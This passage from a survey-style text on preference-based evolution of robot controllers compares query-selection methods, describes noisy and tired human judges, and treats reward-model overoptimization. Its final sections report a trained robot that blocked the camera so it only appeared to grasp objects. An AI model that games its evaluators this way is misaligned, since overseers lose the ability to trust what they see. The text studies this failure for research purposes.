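A different rule gives credit for uncertainty as well as quality. Sebag, Akrour and Schoenauer (2015), in *Learning with the human in the loop*, describe it as part of Programming by Feedback, their method for training controllers from an expert's choices between pairs. The program compares a new behaviour y with the best one so far, y*, and looks for the y with the highest expected utility of selection:

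EUS(y) = P(y beats y*) × U(y, given that y wins) + P(y* beats y) × U(y*, given that y* wins)

U is the model's estimate of a behaviour's value, updated with the expert's answer. Suppose y* is worth 5, one candidate is certainly worth 5.5, and another is equally likely to be worth 8 or 2. A rule that picked the highest expected value would choose the first candidate, at 5.5 against 5. But if the second turns out to be worth 2, the program still has y*. If the expert always answers correctly, the second candidate's EUS is therefore ½ × 8 + ½ × 5 = 6.5, so the program shows that one.

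Under a more far-sighted rule, the program would compute, for each possible answer, the best behaviour it could find after learning from that answer. This requires two extra optimisations per candidate, and Sebag and colleagues prove that EUS does almost as well without them. In one test, CMA-ES searched over the 210 weights of a neural network that controlled a bicycle, and a simulated expert judged the behaviours. The program needed about 15 queries on average to solve the task.

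Their experiments in a small grid world also show that the choice of query affects how many mistakes the user makes. The simulated expert erred more often when two behaviours were close in value. When the program assumed a less reliable expert, it learned a smoother model and chose close pairs more often, so the expert gave more wrong answers.

### Questions that separate rival models

If the aim is to improve the user model, one approach is to train several models and show the user a pair of behaviours for which the models' predictions differ. Suppose five models all fit her answers so far, but three predict that she will prefer A and two predict B. Her answer will show that at least two of the models predicted wrongly. This approach suits methods that, like Schmidt and Lipson's, evolve many candidate models at once.

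But models can also disagree because two behaviours are almost equally good. Her answer is then close to a coin toss, and it would be a mistake to discard any model because of it. Information gain takes this into account:

Gain(Q) = H(answer | Q) − E_ω[ H(answer | Q, ω) ]

Q is the query, and ω is the list of weights for how much the user cares about each feature of a behaviour. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a choice between two behaviours, it is 1 bit when the user is equally likely to choose either and 0 when her choice is certain. H(answer | Q) is the program's uncertainty about her answer. H(answer | Q, ω) is the uncertainty that would remain if the program had her exact weights, and E_ω averages this over all the weights the program treats as possible. Subtracting that average removes the uncertainty caused by randomness in her choices, leaving only the uncertainty that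 her answer can reduce.

In the invented example below, the program thinks it equally likely that the user cares about progress or about steadiness.

| Query | Chance she picks the first robot if she cares about progress | Chance if she cares about steadiness | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far along but wobbly, or steady but slow | 95% | 5% | 0.71 bits |
| Slightly further along, or slightly steadier | 55% | 45% | 0.007 bits |
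| Rounds the wall, or falls over at once | 95% | 95% | 0 bits |

For the first pair, each answer has an overall chance of 50%, so H(answer | Q) is 1 bit. Knowing which kind of user she is would still leave 0.29 bits of uncertainty, so the gain is the difference, 0.71 bits. The two kinds of user also disagree about the second pair, but the gain from her answer there is about a hundredth as large.

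### Why an accurate model produces mediocre queries

In their paper on robot handovers, Dennler and colleagues explain what happens when a program chooses queries by information gain alone. They assume that each behaviour's descriptor is a point in a ball of radius 1. The user's preferences are an arrow from the centre, and her reward for a behaviour is how far its point lies along the arrow. If the arrow has length 1, the worst behaviour gets −1 and the best gets 1.

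They calculate H(answer | Q) from the program's single best estimate of the arrow. This term is highest when all the behaviours in the query have the same estimated reward, because the program then can't predict which one she will choose. The other term, the randomness in her choices, is lowest when the behaviours are as far apart as possible. The best query by this measure is therefore a set of widely separated behaviours with equal estimated rewards.

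Behaviours tied at a high estimated reward can't be far apart. Two points with an estimated reward of h can be at most 2√(1 − h²) apart. This maximum falls from 2 when h is 0 to 0.87 when h is 0.9, and at the top of the ball there is only one point. The formula therefore favours points around the equator, where the estimated reward is 0, halfway between the worst and the best.

While the estimate is wrong, that equator is tilted relative to the user's real preferences, so she likes some of the behaviours and dislikes others. As the estimate improves, the tilt disappears and the rewards of all the behaviours approach 0. The program then shows her mediocre behaviours that differ mainly in ways she doesn't care about. They may look very different, but she has no reason to prefer one. Dennler and colleagues point out that she sees no progress just as the model is becoming accurate.

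### Showing what the search is trying anyway

If the user is to see progress, the program can simply show her the candidates that the search is producing. SortCMA, from *Optimizing Algorithms From Pairwise User Preferences*, does this without any user model. CMA-ES draws each generation from a bell-shaped cloud of points, described by its centre (the mean) and its width in each direction (the covariance). Once the user has sorted the candidates, the one in place k out of λ gets the weight

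w_k = log((λ + 1)/2) − log(k)

With six candidates, the weights from best to worst are 1.25, 0.56, 0.15, −0.13, −0.36 and −0.54, so the user's favourite counts more than twice as much as the runner-up. CMA-ES moves the centre of its search distribution towards the candidates she liked and stretches the distribution in promising directions. When she is satisfied, she compares the best candidates from every generation and picks a winner.

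The sorting routine also determines which pair of behaviours the user sees next. Maystre and Grossglauser found that choosing pairs by repeated sorting works much better than choosing them at random.

Researchers used SortCMA to tune the 35 settings of a commercial depth camera in about half an hour, over 15 generations, judging the images by eye. By the fourth generation, with the camera's laser on, every sample showed a V-shaped object that the default settings had blurred. CMA-ES normally uses 14 candidates for 35 settings, so fully sorting 15 generations would take over 500 comparisons. A person can do that with still images, which take seconds to compare, but not with robots that they have to watch for a while.

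As the search narrows, the candidates look more alike, so SortCMA lets the user leave a choice to a simple rule, such as picking the denser depth image. In later generations, the researchers let a rule decide nearly half the pairs, so the person gave no preference for those.

They also ran SortCMA on simulated test problems, reversing each answer with a fixed probability. The search still converged for a wide range of error rates. The largest errors often came from the final comparison between the generations' best candidates, where one wrong answer can eliminate the best result of the run.

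The other application was a robot that had to move through crowds of pedestrians in four simulated environments. The researchers set a goal for each environment, such as "follow the crowd, then wait before crossing", and chose whichever path came closer to it. They compared the results with the robot's default settings, with settings tuned to a hand-written formula, and with PrefGP, a method that asks selected questions and fits a reward function to the answers. They also surveyed 150 people and analysed the answers of the 113 who passed the checks and watched every video to the end.

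When people rated each robot separately, with collisions marked, SortCMA's robot was always among the best rated. The results were mixed when people ranked the four robots side by side without collision marks. In one environment, 68% preferred SortCMA's robot to the one tuned by formula, and in another the two were statistically tied. In the other two, clear majorities preferred both the robot tuned by formula and the one with default settings to SortCMA's. PrefGP's robot came last, or statistically tied for last, in every environment. The survey didn't test how well SortCMA learns a person's preferences, because the people ranking the robots hadn't done the tuning.

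The researchers also trained a reward model on the choices they had made during the SortCMA runs, then optimised the robot for that model. The resulting robot never reached its goal in the example they show, and they report similar failures elsewhere. The model was a weighted sum of the simulator's standard measurements, such as path length and distance from pedestrians. These failures are a good reason to search directly when the available measurements can't capture what the user wants, though the model might have worked with a better behaviour descriptor.

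### CMA-ES-IG

Dennler and colleagues designed CMA-ES-IG to keep the improvement that comes from CMA-ES while making the behaviours easier to tell apart. Each round has five steps:

1. Draw a large number of points from the current CMA-ES cloud. Each point is a possible behaviour descriptor.
2. Sort the points into K groups with K-means. This procedure starts with K provisional centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the centres settle.
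3. Show the user the K behaviours at those centres, and let her rank them.
4. Update the user model, using Bayes' rule to revise the probability of each possible ω.
5. Update the mean and covariance of the cloud from the same ranking, as in ordinary CMA-ES.

K-means prevents near-duplicates in a query. In the simplest case, with one dimension and two behaviours per query, two random draws from the cloud are less than half a standard deviation apart 28% of the time, while the two K-means centres of a large sample are always about 1.6 standard deviations apart. As the cloud moves towards behaviours the user likes, the centres move with it.

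Despite its name, CMA-ES-IG never calculates the information gain of a query. It uses k-means in place of the part of the formula that favours distance between behaviours, and it doesn't look for behaviours that the current estimate rates equally. The program uses the user model only to estimate what the user wants, not to choose queries. With that estimate, it can also show her the behaviour it predicts she would like best.

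### Simulated users

Dennler and colleagues compared CMA-ES-IG with plain CMA-ES and with information gain, using 100 simulated users with random preferences. Each user ranked four behaviours in each of 30 rounds, with errors that followed the choice model. All three methods updated the user model in the same way, so they differed only in how they chose which behaviours to show.

The table shows alignment and quality, each averaged over the whole session. Alignment measures how closely the direction of the estimated preferences matches that of the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. Quality is the true reward of the behaviours shown to the user.

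| Dimensions | Alignment: information gain | Alignment: CMA-ES | Alignment: CMA-ES-IG | Quality: information gain | Quality: CMA-ES | Quality: CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 32 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

Information gain learned the preferences better than CMA-ES-IG with 4 or 8 dimensions, but worse with 16 or 32. CMA-ES-IG's lead over plain CMA-ES in alignment was statistically significant only with 32 dimensions. Even then, its alignment of 0.52 was poor, equivalent to an angle of nearly 60 degrees between the estimated and true preferences.

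CMA-ES-IG showed the best behaviours in every case. Information gain's scores of 0 are less bad than they look, because behaviours spread evenly around an equator cancel out in the average. A query with one good and one bad behaviour would also score 0, so we can't tell from these scores whether the queries became more uniformly mediocre as the model improved.

Information gain is also much slower to compute. With 32 dimensions, finding each query took 6,256 milliseconds, against 5.3 for CMA-ES-IG. Someone who spends a minute on each ranking could tolerate a six-second wait. But the wait was only 0.4 seconds with 4 dimensions, so it would probably be much longer with the hundreds of dimensions that practical descriptors can have.

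The researchers repeated the comparison on four simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft, driving, designing a robot's face, and designing its voice. All used four-dimensional descriptors, and CMA-ES-IG again showed the best behaviours. Information gain had the highest alignment on every task, but the researchers report that CMA-ES-IG was never more than 0.03 lower, a difference they consider too small for a user to notice. The 0.03 limit is doubtful for the voice task, because the main results list alignments of 0.80 for CMA-ES-IG and 0.85 for information gain, though the appendix lists 0.93 and 0.94.

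### People ranking two robots

Fourteen people aged 19 to 32 then tried the three methods on real robots. They taught a JACO robot arm to hand them a marker, a cup or a spoon, and they taught Blossom, a small table-top robot, to express happiness, sadness or anger. Each person did three trials with each robot, one per method, without knowing the methods' names.

On each screen, participants watched three movements and dragged them into order. They could save a favourite to refer back to and press a button to see the movement the model predicted they would like best. A handover took 9 seconds and a gesture took 5. An autoencoder had compressed each handover into four numbers and each gesture into six.

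After each trial, participants rated how much the robot had adapted to them and how easy it was to teach. After each set of three trials, they ranked the methods, with 2 points for the best and 0 for the worst. The table gives the averages for both robots together.

| | CMA-ES-IG | CMA-ES | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot adapted | 5.18 | 4.69 | 4.48 |
| Easy to use | 5.50 | 4.87 | 5.13 |
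| Preference among the methods | 1.48 | 0.89 | 0.63 |

People thought the robot adapted significantly more with CMA-ES-IG than with either of the other methods. They also found CMA-ES-IG significantly easier to use than plain CMA-ES, which fits the idea that similar movements are hard to rank. The difference in ease between CMA-ES-IG and information gain could be due to chance. The gaps in the ratings are modest, at 0.4 to 0.7 of a point on a scale given as 0 to 8 in the main text and 1 to 7 in the appendix. The overall preference for CMA-ES-IG was much clearer.

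These are opinions about the teaching process. Nobody knows the participants' true preferences, so we can't tell from the study which method learned them best. Information gain learned preferences best in the simulations with descriptors of four numbers, but the participants liked it least. A user who sees no improvement may well stop answering, so slightly less informative queries that keep her answering might work better. The study supports this idea but doesn't settle it, because it had only 14 participants, all from a university.

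CMA-ES-IG would also need changes to guide the evolution of a controller. K-means produces points in descriptor space, and a point such as "halfway along the wall, facing right" doesn't specify which neural network would take the robot there. In the robot tasks, Dennler and colleagues showed users the recorded behaviour closest to each point, and they list this dependence on existing, successful behaviours as a main limitation. An evolutionary search could instead group the controllers in its current population by descriptor and show the one nearest to each group's centre, but Dennler and colleagues didn't test this.

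### Behaviours the search has not found

No rule for choosing queries can show the user a behaviour that the search hasn't produced. If every robot in the population is standing at the wall, she can only say which is the least bad. Her answers may gradually draw the search towards the edge, but only if the search happens to produce robots that get slightly closer to it each time.

*Avoiding local optima with user demonstrations and low-level control* (Celis, Hornby and Bongard, 2013) lets the user demonstrate a solution instead. She controls the robot directly and can take it past the obstacle, even if evolution has never found a way around it. A demonstration is more tiring to give than a preference, so the program stores it and reuses it throughout the search, much as a user model reuses past answers.

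Celis and colleagues tested user demonstration on a robot that had to walk and avoid an obstacle, a task with an obvious local optimum. They compared it with fully automatic searches that used two kinds of fitness function. One described only the overall goal and could leave the search stuck at the local optimum, while the other was more specific and designed to prevent this. They report that demonstration beat most, but not all, variants of the automatic searches. To write the more specific function, however, a designer has to know what the local optimum is and how to express the way out as a formula, whereas a user giving a demonstration only has to be able to steer the robot past the obstacle.

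## Users who make mistakes, tire or change their minds

The user may answer even a well-chosen query wrongly because she slips, judges by the wrong criterion, gets tired, or changes her mind about what a good robot looks like. Asking her again helps only with slips.

### Kinds of wrong answer

A slip is a random error, most likely when two behaviours are close in value. According to *Programming by Feedback*, slips are a particular risk at the start of a run, when every robot is bad and the user may see no point in telling them apart, and at the end, when every robot is good and the differences are hard to see. In both cases, a user who gets little in return for her effort may answer less consistently, which makes the next robots worse and discourages her further.

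A biased user makes the same mistake every time. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, a 2025 paper on learning from human feedback, describes one cause. When a person sees only part of a behaviour, her preference depends on what she thinks the robot can do next. In the paper's example, she compares the first steps of a risky route and a safe one. If she overestimates the robot, she prefers the risky step, even though the robot would do better on the safe route. At the wall, a user might keep choosing robots that lurch towards the edge because she pictures them walking round it, even if a robot with four rigid legs can't recover from the lurch.

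Tired users give fewer answers, and probably worse ones. They may make mistakes more often or fall into a habit, such as always choosing the robot on the left.

A user's preferences can also change during a run, but the preference table gives her early answers the same weight as new ones. This is a problem if she starts judging the robots by a different criterion. While most robots fall over, she may prefer whichever gets furthest. Once they all get round the wall, she may care more about a smooth walk, and would now reverse some of her early answers. Simply becoming harder to please does no harm, because she can still put two old robots in the same order.

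### How one slip spreads

The wall system places each new controller by binary search and infers the remaining comparisons from transitivity. If there are again 16 judged controllers, numbered from 1 as the worst, and a new one belongs between 10 and 11, placing it correctly takes six answers. The table shows what happens if exactly one of those answers is wrong.

| Wrong answer is against | New controller ends up | Comparisons now wrong |
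|---|---|---|
| 16 | at the top | 6 |
| 1 | at the bottom | 10 |
| 8 | between 7 and 8 | 3 |
| 12 | between 12 and 13 | 2 |
| 10 | between 9 and 10 | 1 |
| 11 | between 11 and 12 | 1 |

Each wrong comparison puts two wrong entries in the preference table, because the table has an entry for each order of the pair. One wrong answer in a comparison with controller 1 therefore creates 20 wrong entries. It also ends the search, so the user never gets a question that could reveal the mistake.

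The ranking can then get worse even if she makes no more mistakes. The misplaced controller is now at the bottom, so the program asks her to compare it with every new controller that doesn't go straight to the top. Suppose the next one belongs between 5 and 6. She correctly prefers the misplaced controller, and the program puts the new one at the bottom, even though it is better than controllers 1 to 5.

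If each answer is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that six in a row are right is 0.9⁶, or 53%, and the chance that all 30 answers in a half-hour run are right is about 4%. But a constant error rate probably exaggerates how often the worst mistakes happen. If users mostly confuse similar behaviours, the most likely mistakes here are in the comparisons with 10 and 11, and each of those spoils only one comparison.

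To find slips, the program has to ask questions whose answers it could have inferred. *From Top-Right to User-Right*, a 2024 study of where people like to see labels beside points, checks each participant's answers with the coefficient of consistency, a standard measure that equals 1 if no three options form a circle, in which she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A user who has a firm ranking but slips on 10% of her answers will produce a circle in about 9% of groups of three, while random answers produce one in 25%. But a consistent bias produces no circles, so the measure can't detect it. *Programming by Feedback* points out that the computer can't tell whether a user's consistent preferences also fit her goal.

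### A model that expects mistakes

One defence is to treat each answer as evidence that may be wrong. Programming by Feedback does this with a threshold, δ. If z is how much more the user values behaviour y than behaviour y′, the probability that she picks y is:

- 0 if z < −δ
- 1 if z > δ
- (δ + z) / 2δ otherwise

With δ = 0.5, she picks the better behaviour 60% of the time when the gap is 0.1, 80% when it is 0.3, and always when it is more than 0.5. A poster for the paper gives the last line of the formula as (1 + z)/2, which is correct only when δ is 1.

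The program doesn't know δ, so it treats every value from 0 to some maximum M as equally likely. Averaging over these values gives, for gaps no larger than M,

P(y over y′) = 1/2 + (z / 2M) × (1 + ln(M / |z|))

With M = 1, a gap of 0.1 gives 67%, a gap of 0.5 gives 92%, and a gap of 1 gives 100%.

The program considers many possible sets of preferences. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of each set by the chance that a user with those preferences would have given that answer. Suppose a user picks the wrong option by mistake in a pair where her true preferences have a gap of 0.5. The program then multiplies the probability of her true preferences by 0.08, instead of the 0.92 it would have used for a correct answer. Later answers can reverse this setback. But if the gap is M or more, the formula gives the wrong answer a chance of 0, so a single mistake permanently rules out her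 true preferences. M must therefore be larger than any gap at which a user might make a mistake.

The program also assumes a separate δ for each answer. With one fixed δ, a single very large mistake could prevent it from identifying preferences that are otherwise consistent. A separate δ makes learning slower but more robust, and the researchers think it suits a user who changes her mind. But the program multiplies in every answer, old or new, so after a real change of mind it will search for a compromise between two sets of preferences.

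When a simulated user judged attempts to balance a pole on a cart, the program needed two answers on average, however noisy they were, so the task was too easy to show much about mistakes. In a harder grid world, progress depended more on the simulated user's actual accuracy than on the accuracy the program assumed. The program learned faster from an accurate user whose accuracy it underestimated than from a less accurate user whose accuracy it assumed correctly. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag reported the same result for an earlier version in *Interactive Robot Education*.

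They also tested that version on a real robot, with themselves as the judges. A small e-puck robot had to drive up to another robot whose lights were on. The e-puck demonstrated one behaviour at a time, and the judge touched its front sensors if the behaviour was better than the best so far, or its back sensors if it was worse. This halves the viewing, but the judge has to compare each behaviour with her memory of the best one.

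In all five runs, the robot learned to reach the target within five answers. In one run, the judge's third answer wrongly favoured a behaviour that spent much less time at the target. The program then rated having nothing in sight as the best situation, and the robot went astray, but it recovered after the next answer. This is encouraging, but the robot had only 16 possible situations and five actions, and Akrour and colleagues didn't repeat the test without the noise model.

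Another defence is to limit how much the learned model can change the score. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) start with a reward written or learned beforehand and add a correction between −1 and 1, trained on comparisons. They report that this keeps learning robust when the answers are noisy. The product used in the wall system protects task fitness less, so a model trained on wrong answers can do more harm.

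Alternatively, the program can rely less on individual pairs. The 2025 paper *Similarity as Reward Alignment* describes a method that learns what the preferred behaviours have in common and scores new behaviours by their similarity to the whole preferred set. Its results stayed stable with up to 20% of the answers wrong, while the results of other methods fell by as much as 73% on some datasets. Some of those methods did better than this one when there were few errors.

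### Asking again

If a user's slips are independent, repeating questions reduces their effect. The program could ask each question twice, ask a third time if the answers differ, and use the majority answer. For a user who is right 90% of the time, the majority answer would be right 97% of the time, and the chance of six correct steps in a row would rise from 53% to 84%. But the six steps would take about 13 answers on average, so a half-hour run with 30 answers would place only two controllers.

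Repeating a question also helps least when the user is most likely to make mistakes. If two behaviours are so similar that she picks the better one 55% of the time, taking the majority of three answers raises that to only 57%.

The racing method in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* decides how often to repeat a comparison. It picks the best few of K controllers as parents by comparing every trial of one controller with every trial of another. After n trials each, it calculates the share that the first controller won and puts an interval around it:

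share won ± √( ln(2K²N / p) / 2n )

N is the maximum number of trials per controller, and p is the accepted chance of choosing the wrong parents. A comparison of two controllers ends once the interval no longer contains 1/2. The program selects a controller when enough others are certain to rank below it, and rejects one when enough are certain to rank above it. The race ends when the program has selected or rejected every controller, or when the trials run out.

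One set of tests used K = 10, N = 300 and p = 5%. With these settings, if one controller wins 90% of the time, its interval excludes 1/2 after about 44 trials. A controller that wins 70% of the time needs about 175 trials, and one that wins 60% needs about 700, which is more than the limit of 300. With 44 trials of each controller, the program makes 44² = 1,936 comparisons. A person could pair each trial with one trial of the other controller and get the same interval from only 44 answers, but that is still more than she gives in a whole run at the wall.

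The tests involved no people or robots. On artificial data, over 1,000 repetitions of each setting, the race needed far fewer trials than an older race based on numerical scores, and in most cases it was at least as accurate. The researchers then evolved rules for dosing simulated cancer patients over six months. They used a fixed rule to compare patients, ranking a patient who survived above one who died. Between two survivors, they ranked higher the one who did at least as well on both final tumour size and worst toxicity. No other method they tested did better on both measures.

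In these tests the judge never made a mistake, and all the randomness came from the trials. The same interval would work for a judge who makes mistakes at random, but it would need more data. If she reverses 10% of her answers, a controller that would win 90% of comparisons with an error-free judge wins only 82%, and the number of trials needed rises from 44 to 69.

Such certainty may not be worth the effort. The researchers suggest that the search could accept more mistakes, because later generations can remove a poor parent. They also suggest that a trained model could answer some of the questions when the judge is a human expert.

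Repeating a question doesn't help if the user overestimates what the robot can do, because she will give the same answer each time and the interval will narrow around the wrong result. The same is true if she can't see the feature that matters. If she has changed her mind, pooling her old and new answers may give a result near 1/2, as if she had no preference. If she remembers her first answer and repeats it, the program counts one judgement as two.

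### Letting her say "about the same"

Allowing ties would also prevent some mistakes. If the user called two robots equal, a binary search could place them side by side and stop, instead of moving the new one up or down the ranking on a guess.

The race counts a tie as half a win for each controller, but too many ties give it little information. In the cancer test, two patients who both died counted as a tie, so if 80% of patients died, at least 64% of pairs would be ties. When the researchers changed the simulation so that more patients survived, the two preference-based methods achieved higher survival rates than all the others. The same shortage of information would arise if every robot in an early population fell over.

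A scale with more steps can separate firm preferences from weak ones. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a 2026 study of how people compare written answers from a language model, offered five choices, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". People often failed to repeat their "slightly better" judgements when asked again, so the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. This removes many mistakes, but also the close comparisons that a search needs once all its robots are good.

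### How consistent people are

There is little evidence on how often people contradict themselves when they compare robots. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated their comparisons of text answers after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. If each person had a fixed preference and made mistakes independently each time, 68% agreement would mean that about 80% of their choices were right. Six choices in a row would all be right only 26% of the time. But some of the ten may have changed their minds, and the results for text may not apply to robots.

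*InterSocialBench*, a 2026 benchmark, is closer to robotics, though its scenarios are also written. People chose what a companion robot should do in a home, and each person answered one question twice. Their top choice was the same both times in 43 cases and different in 56. With only one repeated question per person, the researchers can't separate inattention from preferences that really vary.

Users also differ in how consistently they answer. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, a 2024 study of moral choices, found that only 5 of 52 participants answered every repeated scenario the same way. Most were consistent more than 90% of the time overall, but on the controversial scenarios individual consistency ranged from 50% to 100%. A program that assumes one error rate for all users would therefore give some users' answers too much weight and others' too little.

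Researchers often plan their studies to avoid tiring participants. *CRED*, for example, limited its user study to three conditions. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) gives a rare measurement of how quickly people answer. Ten adults with paralysis watched videos of a robot helping to prepare a meal and compared its possible settings in pairs. Covering all the pairs would have taken 153 comparisons, but participants had completed only about 41 when the researchers stopped the session after 30 minutes. They made about one comparison every 44 seconds, slightly faster than the simulated user at the wall, which answered once a minute.

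Participants rated the comparisons as more demanding than either a questionnaire, which took about four minutes, or describing their reactions in their own words, which took about six. One person did the comparisons immediately before the spoken task and was still severely fatigued during it. So half an hour of comparisons can exhaust some users, although people without such impairments might manage more. Shankar and colleagues measured time and workload, but not whether later answers were less reliable.

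Response time could help a program detect weak preferences without extra questions. *ResponseRank*, a 2025 paper, reviews evidence that people often take longer to choose between options that are closer in value. If the user takes ten seconds to choose between two robots, the program could trust her answer less than one she gave immediately. But she may also be slow because she is tired or because the video is complicated, so the program should compare her times with her usual pace.

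### What a simulated user can test

The 300 half-hour searches at the wall would have kept a person judging for 150 hours. A simulated user does not tire and applies the same rule in every run, so the experimenter can change one part of the method and attribute any difference in the results to that change. The experimenter also knows the simulated user's true preferences and can measure how well the model learned them. With real people, the experimenter usually has no record of their true preferences to check the model against, as in the study of CMA-ES-IG.

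Experimenters can add human weaknesses one at a time. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, a 2026 paper, lists five from an earlier benchmark called B-Pref:

- choosing at random to some degree
- giving more weight to the end of a clip than to the beginning
- reversing an answer by mistake
- skipping a pair when both clips are poor
- calling two similar clips equal

These cover slips, ties and one simple bias, but not a user who tires or discovers halfway through that she cares about something else.

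A simulated user's preferences can also differ from those of real people. It usually prefers the behaviour that earns more of a reward written by a programmer. In the main tests by Cao and colleagues, for example, a script compared clips by the task's true reward, which was hidden from the learning program. If people judge by something the reward leaves out, such as how smoothly the robot moves, a method that performs well with a simulated user may have learned a preference few people hold.

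Some studies now add a small test with people. For *PAWS*, a 2026 method for learning from comparisons, ten people each compared 50 pairs of robot videos for each of two tasks, button pressing and door opening. The resulting 500 answers per task were enough to check that the method can work with people's judgements, but far fewer than a simulated user can supply.

### Thirteen search methods and an unreliable judge

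Powers and colleagues used simulated users to measure how much mistakes harm a search. They ran each of 13 search methods 120 times on each of 24 standard mathematical test functions, with direct access to the function. Then they repeated the runs with a simulated user who only said which of two candidates was better, and a binary tree turned the answers into scores. They tested eight levels of accuracy, from 100% down to 50%, by reversing each answer with a probability fixed for that level. Every run tried 5,000 candidates.

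With perfect answers, the tree did at least as well as direct access in nearly every combination, and often significantly better. The main exception was a method that estimates slopes from small random steps, which did worse with the tree on 12 of the 24 functions. Powers and colleagues suggest that the tree's scores may change the landscape, making local optima easier to avoid.

At 95% accuracy, the tree did significantly worse in 34% of the combinations and significantly better in only two. Such a small error rate matters partly because a late candidate needs about 12 answers to reach its place, even in a perfectly balanced tree, and the chance that all 12 are right is only 54%. The program never goes back to check them. SortCMA also received answers reversed at a fixed rate, but it sorts a new set of candidates in each generation, so most mistakes affect only one step of the search.

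Some of the results are hard to interpret. At 50% accuracy the answers are random, yet Powers and colleagues report that the tree still did significantly better than direct access to the true function in about half the combinations. They don't explain this result. They also tested whether the methods kept their ranking when a perfectly accurate simulated person replaced the function. The share of unchanged ranks is about 87% in the text but 77% in a figure caption.

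The experiment is also unrealistic in ways that could make the results look either worse or better than they would with real users. Powers and colleagues acknowledge that people probably make fewer mistakes when one candidate is much better. With a fixed error rate, an excellent candidate is as likely to lose to a terrible one as to a close rival, so the results may exaggerate the harm from mistakes. But the simulated user had no biases and never tired. Even with a balanced tree, each run would have needed about 52,000 answers, which would take a person answering once a minute more than a month without a break.

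As a next step, they propose a test with real people on a problem whose goal can also be written as a formula. Comparing people's judgments with the formula would show how often people are wrong, whether their mistakes depend on how close the candidates are, and how much a search loses by relying on those judgments.

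## When evolution finds behaviours the model wrongly rates highly

The user model will make mistakes even if the user never does, because it learns from a few dozen answers and then scores thousands of controllers that nobody has judged. It rates some too low and some too high. These errors don't average out, because evolution discards the controllers that the model underrates and copies the ones it overrates. As a result, a model can predict the user's answers well and still lead the search to robots the user dislikes.

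### The best score out of 30

In a hypothetical population of 30 controllers, the model's score for each one is its true quality (how much the user would like it) plus an error. Quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

The highest of 30 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score is about 2.04 × 1.41 = 2.9. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of that, and the winner's true quality is only about 1.4. The gap widens as the number of candidates grows:

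| Candidates | Best score | True quality of that candidate | Quality a perfect model would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 300 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 3,000 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The wall search runs roughly 3,000 trials between one answer and the next.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule. When quality and error both average zero, the expected quality is the score multiplied by Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)). Measured in standard deviations of quality, if the errors had half the standard deviation of quality, the highest-scoring of 30 behaviours would score about 2.3 and have an expected quality of 1.8. If they had twice the standard deviation, it would score about 4.6 and have an expected quality of 0.9. A higher score still means a higher expected quality, so under these assumptions a harder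 search improves quality by less than the scores suggest but doesn't reduce it.

Evolved candidates are related, so the model's errors on them are not independent. A mutated copy of an overrated controller usually behaves much like its parent, so it gets a similar descriptor and a similar undeserved score. Errors can therefore build up over generations, just as quality does. They also tend to grow as the search moves away from the behaviours the user has judged.

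The errors need not follow a normal distribution. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) studies robots that plan by searching for actions a learned preference model rates highly, and proves a limit that holds for any error distribution. If a program selects the top k of N candidates, errors with a standard deviation of σ can exaggerate the group's advantage over the average candidate by at most σ√(N/k − 1). For the single best of 30 candidates, the limit is 5.4σ, compared with 1.4σ in the normal case. If four are selected, the limit is 2.5σ. The model would reach 5.4σ only if it greatly overrated one controller and made the same error about all the others.

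### Behaviours unlike any she has judged

Suppose every robot the user has judged is still in front of the wall, and she has always preferred the one nearer the right-hand edge. The model learns that further right is better, which holds for every robot she has seen. Then the search produces a robot that runs to the right for the whole trial, far past the edge. The model gives it the highest score in the population, although the user would call it useless. Her answers were all correct, but she has judged no robots past the edge, so the model has no data showing where going further right stops being better.

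Gao and colleagues give a similar example from language models. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. They call this "extremal Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They think it is the main reason true quality eventually falls in their experiments while the predicted score keeps rising.

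*Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the evolutionary search for computer programs, illustrates the same problem with proteins. The researchers trained a model on variants close to the natural form of a green fluorescent protein, then used it to guide a search through more distant ones. The predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

### When the user herself is misled

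The model can also correctly predict that the user will like a behaviour when the user has misjudged what the robot is doing. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing programs from people's comparisons of clips one or two seconds long. OpenAI's announcement of the research, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes the best-known failure from this work, which is not in the paper's main text. A robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

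Training reinforced whatever the evaluators approved of, and from that camera angle a hand in front of an object looked like a grasp. The robot could learn this behaviour without any intention to deceive. A model that gave the behaviour a high score was correctly predicting the evaluators' answers.

Showing the user the highly rated behaviour helps tell the two problems apart. If she rejects it, the model was wrong, and her answer will help correct it. If she likes it until she sees it from another angle, she was misled, and more answers from the first camera would only train the model to repeat her mistake. The remedy is to change what she sees, as the researchers did when they added thick white lines to the picture to help the evaluators judge depth.

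### Measurements in language models and robots

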